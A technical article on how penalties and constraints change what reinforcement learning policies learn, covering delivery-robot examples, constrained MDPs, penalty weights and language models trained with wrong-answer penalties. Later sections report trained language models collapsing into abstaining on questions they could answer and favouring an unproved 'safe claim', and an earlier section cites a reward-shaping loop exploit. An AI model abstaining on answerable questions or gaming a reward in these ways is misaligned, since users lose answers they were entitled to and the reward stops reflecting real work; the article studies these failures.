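# How constraints distort what a reinforcement learning policy learns

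## What the learner sees, and where a constraint enters

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that high numbers become more frequent. Engineers use these methods to steer robots and run heating systems, and AI companies use them to train language models. In many of these jobs, some outcomes are unacceptable however high they score. A delivery robot must not run into people, and a heating system must not let an office freeze to save gas. Programmers therefore add constraints. Most ways of adding one change the numbers the program learns from, and the program may then learn to do something nobody wanted, such as standing still.

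### From reward to update

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. At every step, its software reads a state (the robot's position and speed, the destination, and the distance to anyone nearby) and picks an action (a speed and a steering angle). It then receives the next state and a reward, which is 10 on delivery and 0 at every other step. One trip is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor just below 1 for every step of delay. Two routes lead to a certain door, a short one of 36 steps through the crowded lobby and a long one of 69 steps along an empty back corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery is worth about 7 by the short route and about 5 by the long one.

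The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters, written θ, that assigns a probability to each action in each state. At the junction, an untrained policy might choose each route half the time, for an average return of 6. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate that average from experience. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the state, so the lobby has an advantage of +1 and the back corridor has an advantage of −1.

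Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into changes of θ. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give the standard form, which with the advantage as its weight reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J .$$

J is the expected return. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π makes action a more probable in state s. The sign of the advantage A determines whether θ moves that way or the opposite way, and the size of A determines how far. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the states and actions that the current policy produces, in practice a batch of recorded trips. The learning rate α sets the overall step size.

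If a single parameter sets the probability p of taking the lobby at the junction through a logistic curve, ∇ log π is 1 − p for the lobby and −p for the corridor. The average update is then p(1 − p) times the difference between the two returns. At p = 0.5 that is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so training shifts the policy towards the lobby. If both routes led to the same return, the update would be zero. The update is also close to zero when the policy rarely tries one of the routes. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.02, a twenty-fifth as large as at p = 0.5, even though the difference in return is still 2.

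The average return of 6 cancels out of this calculation. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, uses the fact that probabilities sum to one to show that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Subtracting a baseline can also make estimates of the gradient less noisy. The same derivation explains why the algorithm can learn from records of states, actions and rewards, without knowledge of motors or pedestrians. The laws of the environment do not depend on θ, so their gradient with respect to θ is zero. A constraint that the programmer has in mind therefore affects the policy only when it changes those records, the action probabilities, or the calculation that turns them into an update.

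Language models often train without a critic. One such method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each answer the advantage (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. An answer's score is therefore entirely relative to the other answers in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

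### Limits on cost

Nothing so far keeps the robot away from people. The usual way to state the rule is to record a separate number, the cost, say 1 for every contact with a person. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular formulation, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a limit d on expected cost:

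$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d ,$$

where J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected total cost of an episode. Suppose the lobby brings 0.3 contacts per trip on average, the back corridor 0.01, and the limit is 0.1. The best policy under this definition is a lottery. It sends the robot through the lobby on 31 per cent of trips, which uses up the allowance almost exactly and yields a return of 5.6. The limit binds the average only, and it gives no protection to whoever happens to be in the lobby on a given afternoon.

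Other constraints must hold at every step. Wachi and colleagues list versions that cap the expected cost of each step and stricter ones that require the cost of each step to stay under its cap with probability one. Meeting the stricter kind requires looking ahead. Markgraf and colleagues count an action as allowed only if some way of acting afterwards can keep the limit from then on. If a robot needs a metre to stop and someone is standing 80 centimetres in front of it, the robot has no allowed action left, although no contact has occurred.

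*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that such guarantees require a model covering everything relevant that the system and its surroundings might do, whereas methods that put safety into the optimisation objective need no model but can be unsafe during training. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) states that strictly satisfying a constraint at every step is impractical in a random environment, because the cost of a step may follow an unbounded distribution. Krasowski and colleagues report that practitioners often accept a weaker guarantee that excludes unavoidable violations caused by others, such as a collision when a pedestrian walks into a parked robot.

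In theory, an every-step limit can be converted into a cumulative one. *FISAR* (2020) does this by counting violations over the episode and requiring the count not to exceed zero. The conversion works only when the threshold is zero. If the threshold allows an average of 0.1 violations per episode, the policy can violate the limit in some episodes as long as the average stays within the threshold.

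### Six places to put a constraint

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026), a study of heating and ventilation control, distinguishes requirements that enter the learning signal from requirements that enter the action. A finer division sorts requirements by the part of the update they enter.

- The reward: the programmer subtracts a fixed penalty for each contact, which changes the returns and hence the advantages.
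- The executed action: a filter replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one, for instance the nearest (projection). If the filter counts as part of the environment, ∇ log π still refers to the proposed action, while the reward comes from the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues compare this with making the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiating through it.
- The action probabilities: masking sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the policy picks one. The robot then never gathers data on those actions. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), on wireless networks with energy budgets, masking is active only after training, so that violations during training can still provide a learning signal.
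- The end of the episode: a contact stops the trip, and all later reward is lost. A softer form appears in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), where a violation carries a probability δ, larger for worse violations, of forfeiting everything that follows. The code simply multiplies rewards by 1 − δ and puts δ in place of the end-of-episode flag.
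- The penalty weight: a multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds d and falls when it is below, as OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual of a software library, describes. The same trip can therefore earn different rewards early and late in training.
- The scaling of advantages: GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation after the reward and the costs have been added up. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the effective weight of a constraint then depends on how much its cost happens to vary within the group, as well as on the multiplier.

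### Three faults

A constraint method changes the objective when it makes a different policy the best one. Suppose the programmer subtracts 5 for every contact. The lobby now earns 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 and the back corridor 5 − 0.01 × 5 = 4.95, so the ideal policy under this reward takes the lobby every time and hits people at three times the permitted rate. The back corridor becomes the better route only when the penalty per contact exceeds 2/0.29, about 6.9. That figure is the return the robot gives up per contact avoided, which optimisation theory calls the shadow price of the limit. Ending episodes can also change which policy is best, but less visibly. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes how the factor 1 − δ shrinks penalties along with rewards, so a robot that is penalised for power use receives a smaller power penalty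 while it breaks a limit.

A biased gradient leaves the objective unchanged, but the update, averaged over many batches, differs from that objective's gradient. GRPO with small groups is an example. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compared the average update for right-or-wrong rewards in a one-parameter model with the update that very large groups would give. With eight attempts per task, the average update is 93 per cent of the large-group update for a task the model solves half the time, and 54 per cent for a task it solves one time in twenty. Hard tasks therefore have too little influence on the parameters relative to the rest. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, in multi-turn conversations, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the group size.

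Whether an estimate is biased also depends on which data it is averaged over. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward minus group mean is unbiased over all groups, but biased if the average leaves out groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. For a task solved one time in ten, with eight attempts per group, the remaining groups have an average success rate of about 18 per cent, so the baseline is too high. The omitted groups would have added nothing to the update anyway, so the error is in individual advantages and not necessarily in the direction of the gradient.

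The signal can be weak or misleading even when the objective and the formula are both correct. An untrained robot that wanders until time runs out has a return of 0 on every trip, so every advantage and the update are 0. The same happens in GRPO when all eight attempts at a task fail. A penalty for contacts makes the data misleading, because until the first parcel arrives, trips when the robot moved look worse than trips when it stood still.

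The remedies differ because longer training brings a policy closer to the optimum of whatever objective the rewards define. Longer training can overcome a weak signal, since one lucky delivery gives the next update something to reinforce. If the constraint has changed the objective, longer training only makes the policy better at the wrong thing, and the programmer has to rewrite the reward or the limit. If the gradient is biased, more updates of the same kind repeat the error, so the programmer needs a different estimator or, in the GRPO case, more samples per update.

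The heating experiments of Chen and colleagues show both a changed objective and what looks like a weak signal, in the same simulated buildings. Each room must stay within a comfort band, and heating it uses energy and emits carbon. One controller did not learn. It computed each action by solving an optimisation problem over a model of the building. When the penalty weight for discomfort was too low, this controller incurred six times the comfort loss of a version with a hard limit and saved 3 per cent on energy and carbon. Since it did not learn, the fault lay in the objective. The benchmark's own comfort weight is about 3.9 times the shadow price, high enough for the penalised and constrained problems to have the same solution.

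A policy trained at that adequate weight still failed to meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, and measured comfort loss in thousandths per step. The loss fell from 21.9 after about 50,000 steps to 5.7 after 400,000, but was back at 21.2 by 3 million. They conjecture that the signal was too diluted, because all rooms share one reward per step. With a multiplier that kept raising the penalty weight, the loss fell from 21.3 to 1.6 over the same span. Longer training therefore helped when the penalty also grew. However, the late figures rest on two runs per method, and a growing multiplier changes the reward as well as amplifying it.

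When a learned policy breaks a limit, a programmer with a usable model of the environment should solve the penalised problem directly before concluding that the learner is at fault. If that solution also breaks the limit, more training on the same reward will not help.

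## Fixed penalties in the reward

The simplest way to put a limit into the learning signal is to penalise breaking it. At every step the program receives the task reward minus w times the cost, where w is a penalty weight that the programmer picks before training and keeps fixed. The expected return of a policy becomes J_R − wJ_C, which any standard algorithm can maximise. The programmer wants the penalty to change which policy is best, but the new best policy may not be the one that earns the most task reward within the limit.

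### Extra rewards that cancel out

Some additions to the reward never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described them while studying reward shaping, the practice of paying a learner small extra rewards for progress. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to its destination. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

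$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trip of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each step subtracts exactly what the step before it added. If the potential is zero wherever a trip can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. Advantages do not change either, because Φ(s) cancels like any baseline that depends only on the state.

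A penalty for touching people does not have this form. The programmer could force it into the form by setting the potential to −w during a contact and to 0 otherwise. The robot would then lose γw on touching someone and gain w one step later, when it moved away. After discounting, the gain equals the loss, so contacts would carry no net penalty. A penalty works only because no later reward cancels it, and its total depends on what happened along the way.

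*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that if a change to the reward neither comes from a potential nor rescales the whole reward by a positive factor, it may make an inferior policy the best one, unless the programmer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping failures to such changes. For example, a program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. With a potential, it would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis by characterising every change that preserves the best policies in a given task. For example, a contact penalty is harmless in a building where the fastest route is also the emptiest.

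### A limit that no fixed weight reproduces

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 1, the safe route has a return of 6 and a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. A policy is a single number q, the probability of taking the fast route. Its average return is 6 + 4q and its average cost is q, so the best permitted policy has q = 0.5 and an average return of 8.

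With a fixed penalty, the robot instead maximises 6 + (4 − w)q. This is a straight line in q, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat. The last column of the table adds back w times the limit of 0.5.

| Penalty weight | Best policy under the penalty | Return | Cost | Penalised return + 0.5w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always fast | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | always fast | 10 | 1 | 8.5 |
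| 4 | any mixture | 6 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 5 | always safe | 6 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 6 | always safe | 6 | 0 | 9 |

If the penalty is below 4, the robot incurs twice the permitted cost, and if it is above 4, the robot gives up a quarter of the return it could have had. At exactly 4, the shadow price of the limit, every mixture earns the same penalized reward, so the reward does not favor the right one.

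Training near the critical weight is also slow. With a logistic policy, the average update is q(1 − q)(4 − w). At w = 3.9, the update still favours the fast route but is a fortieth of its size without a penalty. At w = 4, it is zero for every q, so only sampling noise moves the policy. A short run near the critical weight can therefore end with a mixture of routes that looks reasonable but would disappear with longer training.

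This seems to conflict with a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). For each weight w, the last column of the table gives the highest value of J_R − w(J_C − d) that any policy achieves, where d is the limit. This value is an upper bound on the best permitted return, because a policy that respects the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the subtraction never lowers its value. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and the best permitted return. Both are 8 in the example, so the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for every constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards in which some policy stays strictly within all the limits.

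The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, although they are complicated functions of a network's parameters. For any two policies, a third policy has exactly the average of their shares, and therefore of their returns and costs. So a plot of the best return against the limit never curves upwards, which makes the gap zero. The result holds approximately for neural networks. If a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, its occupancy measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at a discount factor γ of 0.99. The result can fail when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and plans for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025)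 gives a counterexample.

Paternain and colleagues concluded that the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021). The right penalty weight recovers the best return the constraints permit, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it. Every solution of the constrained problem maximises the penalised reward at that weight, but many policies that are not solutions may also maximise it.

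Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a hallway between them. It earns a weighted bonus for time in each room. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the hallway every other step, which is as often as it can. If one room's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the robot stays in that room for good. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies tie, including the correct one, which picks between its two available moves at random. They expect such ties to be widespread.

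The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains why in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. For any single reward, including one made by merging reward and cost with fixed weights, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning it never randomises. When a limit requires randomising, as in the two-route example, that deterministic policy is wrong.

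Szepesvári's own example also shows that, under a constraint, the best action in a state can depend on where episodes tend to begin, which is not the case under a single reward. A program in a left-hand state can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 in reward but −1 on a second measure. In the right-hand state it earns 1 on both. Only one step counts, and the second measure must average at least 0. If 60 per cent of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right from there with probability 2/3. If 80 per cent do, the probability is only 1/4, because fewer episodes start on the right and offset the −1 from each move. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states more generally that a reward that depends only on state and action, and stays the same over time, cannot express this class of goals.

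A programmer can still get the right mixture with fixed penalties by training one policy with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of 5, then tossing a coin to choose between them before each trip. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss a general version that averages the policies from a sequence of weights, but note that storing all the networks is impractical.

Whether the critical weight causes trouble depends on the robot's other options. If a third route earns 9 and costs 0.5, it is the best permitted choice, and every weight between 2 and 6 selects it. If the third route earns only 7.5, the coin toss is better, and no weight selects the third route. If the building's manager then refuses to let a coin toss decide who gets bumped into, the third route is the best acceptable policy, but a fixed penalty cannot find it. Szepesvári concedes that randomised decisions are hard to justify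 to customers and regulators, but even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known.

### Charging only for the excess

The penalties so far charge for all cost, including the part that the limit allows. Optimisation theory offers two alternatives that charge only for the excess of average cost over the limit, [J_C − d]₊, which is zero when the policy respects the limit:

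$$\text{exact: } J_R - w\,[J_C-d]_+ \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic: } J_R - w\,[J_C-d]_+^2 .$$

With the exact penalty, raising q in the two-route example adds 4 per unit to the penalized return up to q = 0.5 and 4 − w per unit beyond it, so every weight above 4 gives the right policy, q = 0.5. With the quadratic penalty, the best policy is q = 0.5 + 2/w for weights of at least 4, which is 0.7 at a weight of 10, 0.52 at 100 and 0.502 at 1,000. The robot always exceeds the limit because the slope of a squared excess is zero at the limit, so a very small violation adds almost no penalty while the return still rises by 4 per unit. In general, a quadratic penalty matches a binding limit only as its weight goes to infinity.

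The quadratic and exact penalties don't contradict the argument about deterministic policies, because under both of them the penalty per contact is no longer constant. In the gradient of the quadratic penalty, each unit of cost has an effective weight of 2w[J_C − d]₊, which rises with the excess over the limit. Training settles where this weight equals the shadow price of 4. The effective weight of the exact penalty switches between 0 and w as the policy crosses the limit.

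That switch causes problems when a learner works with noisy estimates. With ten trips per batch, a policy exactly at the limit appears to exceed it in about 38 per cent of batches. At w = 100 the average penalty is then about 38 per unit of cost, when a penalty of 4 would hold the policy in place, so training produces a more cautious policy than the limit requires. The gradient is biased even though the objective is right. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, trace this kind of bias to the need to estimate both the constraint's value and its gradient. They use a quadratic penalty to train policies that visit as many different situations as possible within a limit. For a small number of states and actions, they prove that the final policy can come within any chosen tolerance ε of the best value, with an expected violation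 of at most ε. They find the exact penalty more convenient for analysing problems that are already non-smooth.

The programmer must also compute the excess from the average over trips. Penalizing each trip for its own excess brings the original problem back. A fast trip exceeds 0.5 by 0.5, so its penalty is 0.5w, while a safe trip has no penalty. The objective is again a straight line in q, and the tie is now at w = 8.

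If the limit is zero, the ordinary penalty is already exact, because cost cannot be negative and all of it is excess. Any weight above the shadow price then works in principle, which is how a comfort weight of 3.9 times the shadow price could give the right solution in the heating study by Chen and colleagues. In practice, a huge weight is risky even with a zero limit, because the robot can learn to stand still before it has ever made a delivery.

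Combining a linear penalty with a quadratic one, which is called an augmented Lagrangian, avoids the need for an infinite weight. In the two-route example, a linear penalty of 4 flattens the objective, and a quadratic term centred on the limit then makes q = 0.5 the unique best policy, however small the quadratic weight. The linear weight must equal the shadow price, which algorithms usually learn during training with a multiplier. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a quadratic term for violations to such a multiplier and weakens that term where cost responds strongly to the policy's parameters, to avoid overshooting. The term is zero at the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the optimality conditions.

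### What a sweep of fixed weights found

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how return and cost vary with a fixed weight in eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot circles, reaches a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding certain objects or areas. In the other four, a body with legs (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) runs forward as fast as it can under a speed limit. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the last, and did ten runs of 35 million steps for each weight.

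They also rescaled the gradients so that a weight of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. In the two-route example, this would move the critical weight from 4 to 1. The weights in the study therefore do not translate into units of reward, and a fixed weight corresponds to a penalty per violation that changes as the two gradients change size. This makes the sweep a close but inexact test of a fixed penalty in the reward.

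Return and cost both fell as the weight rose, except for small stretches in the box-pushing and Hopper tasks where return rose slightly. The trade-off had a different shape in each task. In the circling task, return dropped steeply once cost fell below about 20 and hardly changed above that. In the button task, return rose with cost along a nearly straight line. Hopper had a flat stretch between costs of about 25 and 300, with steep stretches on either side. The shape affects tuning. A whole range of weights leads to a sharp bend, as with the third route that earns 9. On a straight stretch, a tiny change in weight moves the best policy from one end to the other, as in the two-route example.

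Spoor and colleagues call the weight highly sensitive. They do not report how wide the range of good weights is, but their results at selected weights give some idea. For each task they chose two cost limits and took the best fixed weight for each limit from the sweep, giving 16 cases. In seven, the average cost exceeded the limit, though sometimes narrowly, as with 25.5 against 25 in the goal task. In six, the policy used less than half of the permitted cost. Only three fell between half the limit and the limit. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the smoothing of the curves they used to choose the weights.

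Too much caution reduced the return. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 25, the policy trained with the selected fixed weight had a cost of 3 and a return of 2,669, while the policy trained with an automatically adjusted multiplier had a cost of 22.6 and a return of 3,128.

Runs can also differ widely when their average cost is near the limit. HalfCheetah, with a limit of 400, had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428 across runs. The mean and standard deviation would be almost the same if 28 per cent of runs ended with a cost of 1,000 and the rest with a cost of 0. One would expect such a spread near a critical weight, where each run drifts to one extreme or the other, but other kinds of unstable training could also produce it. An engineer who tunes a weight on the average of several runs and then deploys one of the policies may get one that is far over the limit.

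Searching for a weight takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for a new limit. Each run took about 23 processor core-hours, and a full sweep of one task took about 5,750. In the goal task, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the return at the selected weight from 5.8 to 23.8. Preliminary tests with a different learning algorithm produced differently shaped trade-offs, so a weight tuned for PPO may not suit another algorithm.

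### Limits and prices

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) include this tuning burden in their general case against fixed penalties. They argue that developers should start from the constrained problem when a requirement is non-negotiable. Unlike a bad learning rate, which only leads to a poor solution, a bad penalty weight may change the problem itself, so that training finds an excellent solution to the wrong one. A penalty also allows a large enough gain in performance to outweigh a violation of the requirement.

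Their simplest example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, about 0.52. If we instead minimise cos x + w sin x, any weight w below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which is stricter than necessary. At exactly 1 only these two endpoints tie, so no weight gives the right answer. Reinforcement learning avoids this worse failure when policies may randomise, because the right policy is then always among those that tie. The failure returns with deterministic policies, as with the third route that earns 7.5.

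Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier on two equally large groups of points and required it to assign at least 70 per cent of them to the first group. Of 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100, only 2.15 gave a usable compromise, assigning 76 per cent of the points to the first group with 74 per cent accuracy. The next lower weight, 1, left the share at about 50 per cent, and the next higher, 4.6, raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Using a multiplier instead of a fixed weight gave a share of 70 per cent and 80 per cent accuracy for step sizes from about 0.002 to 100.

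In another experiment, about half of a network's connections had to be switched off. Finding a suitable weight took five more training runs after two extreme values had been tried. Ramirez and colleagues say that switching off too many connections hurt performance, but their figures barely support this, since training accuracy was 99.97 per cent with a quarter of the connections left and 99.99 per cent with half. Both experiments are ordinary supervised learning, where the training data do not depend on the model's behaviour. They show that a weight can be hard to tune, but the robot sweep is better evidence of how often that happens in reinforcement learning.

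Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties "remain valid in many settings". A penalty may suit a quantity that is undesirable but has no natural threshold, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Their criticism also excludes methods that penalise only violations, such as the exact and quadratic penalties. Constrained methods have drawbacks too, including extra settings, less stable training, and limits that hold on the training data but not on new data.

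The choice between a fixed penalty and a limit therefore depends on whether the programmer would accept more of the penalized behavior in return for enough reward. If the reward is measured in money, the right penalty weight for a robot's power use is the price of electricity. A cap on consumption would only stop the robot from making deliveries worth more than the power they need. A weight of 4 on contacts with people makes a contact acceptable whenever it adds more than 4 to the reward. A programmer who would not defend that trade should set a limit on contacts instead.

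## Doing nothing and other cheap ways to avoid a penalty

A penalty can prevent a program from learning the right policy even when that policy would still earn the most reward. Training compares actions at the program's current level of skill, and early on the program rarely succeeds and often breaks rules. Standing still may then earn more than attempting the task, even though attempting it would earn far more after some practice.

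### An attempt or nothing

Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, earning a reward of 10, and breaks a rule with probability q, incurring a penalty of L. Doing nothing earns 0. An attempt earns 10p − qL on average, so it is better than doing nothing only if 10p exceeds qL. An agent early in training, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, does better by not trying once L exceeds 1. A trained agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 does better by trying as long as L is below 90.

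| Penalty L | Value of an attempt, novice | Value of an attempt, trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.95 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 8 |
| 100 | −49.5 | −1 |

At L = 100, the penalty changes the objective so that even a trained agent should do nothing. At L = 10, the objective is fine, since the best policy is active and earns 8 per attempt. The gradient is also correct, because more attempts at a novice's skill level lower the return. But following it leads the agent away from the policy that would be best after practice.

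Once the novice learns to avoid the task, it rarely gets the experience it would need to correct that choice. For a logistic policy that attempts the task with probability x, the average update is x(1 − x)(10p − qL). At x = 0.5, a thousand episodes contain 500 attempts and about 25 successes, from which the policy can improve at the task. At x = 0.01, they contain ten attempts, and a success occurs about once in two thousand episodes, so p stops rising. Even if the policy suddenly had the trained agent's skill, the update towards attempting would be 0.08 at x = 0.01, compared with 2 at x = 0.5. With GRPO at x = 0.01, 92 per cent of groups of eight episodes would contain no attempt, so every advantage in those groups would be zero.

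At L = 10, the novice's average return rises from −2.25 at x = 0.5 to nearly 0 as the novice gradually stops attempting the task, so the learning curve appears to show progress. To detect this, a programmer has to record how often the policy attempts the task, as well as the return.

### Whether skill improves in time

A novice can escape if p rises quickly enough while attempts are still common. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* with language models trained by GRPO on logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The model could claim without proof that the statement follows and receive a small but certain reward. It could instead answer that the statement does not follow and list everything that does, which earned a larger reward if a program accepted the list. When the statement does not follow, the unproved claim is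 wrong but still earns the small reward, so it plays the same role as doing nothing.

For comparison, they trained other models with a reward given to such lists at random, at the rate at which the untrained model got them right. Both rewards were worth the same at the start, but the random one did not increase as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs, the safe claim initially earned more than an attempt. All nine models with the random reward almost stopped attempting. Of the nine with the real check, five kept attempting, two ended in between and two almost stopped. Improvement during training can therefore keep a model attempting, but only if an attempt is initially worth nearly as much as the safe claim. When it was worth 80 per cent as much, no run recovered.

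Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training with a generous reward first and cutting it later. On harder puzzles, they first rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list, which raised the model's success rate from 66 to 77 per cent. They then switched to a reward that, for the original model, favoured the safe claim. In three runs, the prepared model kept giving the correct verdict on at least 67 per cent of the puzzles where the safe claim was wrong. Without preparation, that figure fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered only to between 20 and 47 per cent by the end. In the attempt-or-nothing example, the same schedule would keep L below 1 at first. A learner that has reached p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 tolerates a penalty of almost 17.

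### Language models that stop answering

For a language model, doing nothing usually means replying "I don't know". Developers who want fewer false statements often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model's chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 per cent when λ is 1 and 80 per cent when λ is 4. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the usual penalty of 1 for fixing the threshold regardless of how hard the questions are, and instead adjusts the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate.

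Bottman and Oblomkov tested penalties for wrong answers on school mathematics, using a small model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its break-even penalty was 2.34. At a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, presumably because it improved soon enough to make answering worthwhile. At roughly four times the break-even penalty, both runs ended with the model answering at most 3 per cent of the problems, although any problem it could solve more than nine times in ten was still worth answering.

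Training on hard questions can also make a model abstain on easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, mixed easy and hard trivia questions so that answering all of them lost reward on average. The model's first word committed it to answering or abstaining. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in control runs without the reward updates from hard questions. Those updates had therefore caused the model to abstain on easy questions, through parameters that all questions share. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate parameter for each question would not collapse in this way.

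Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. One might expect this to pull the model back towards answering. But if v is the parameter behind the probability x of answering, and v₀ is its original value, the derivative of the KL penalty is

$$x(1-x)(v-v_0),$$

which contains the same factor x(1 − x) as the reward gradient. Both forces vanish together when x approaches 0. In the silent model, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control run had a size of 108. Che and colleagues note that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would avoid this. Its derivative is x − x₀, where x₀ is the original probability of answering, so the pull remains strong at x = 0.

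The silence is not always permanent. A single run with a larger model collapsed within ten updates and stayed silent for about 6,000, then recovered on most of the easy questions before update 7,900. Anyone who had stopped the run at update 5,000 would have seen no sign of recovery. The collapse occurred with a mixture that Che and colleagues chose so that answering everything would lose reward, and they did not test models that can refuse at any point in their own words.

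One remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report how confident it is. The reward depends on both whether the answer is correct and how accurate the reported confidence is. After training, the programmer decides how confident the model must be to give an answer. With the smaller model, the share of questions answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not carry over to confidence stated in words.

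Changing the reward for abstaining is a cruder way to control how often a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a test that gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and between −1 and 0 for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share answered dropped abruptly, even though a model maximising its expected reward would still answer any question it had more than a 5 per cent chance of getting right. Raising the reward further made little difference. One possible cause is that when a group of sampled responses contains no correct answer, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes a gap of 0.1 between abstaining and answering wrongly count as much as a gap of 1.

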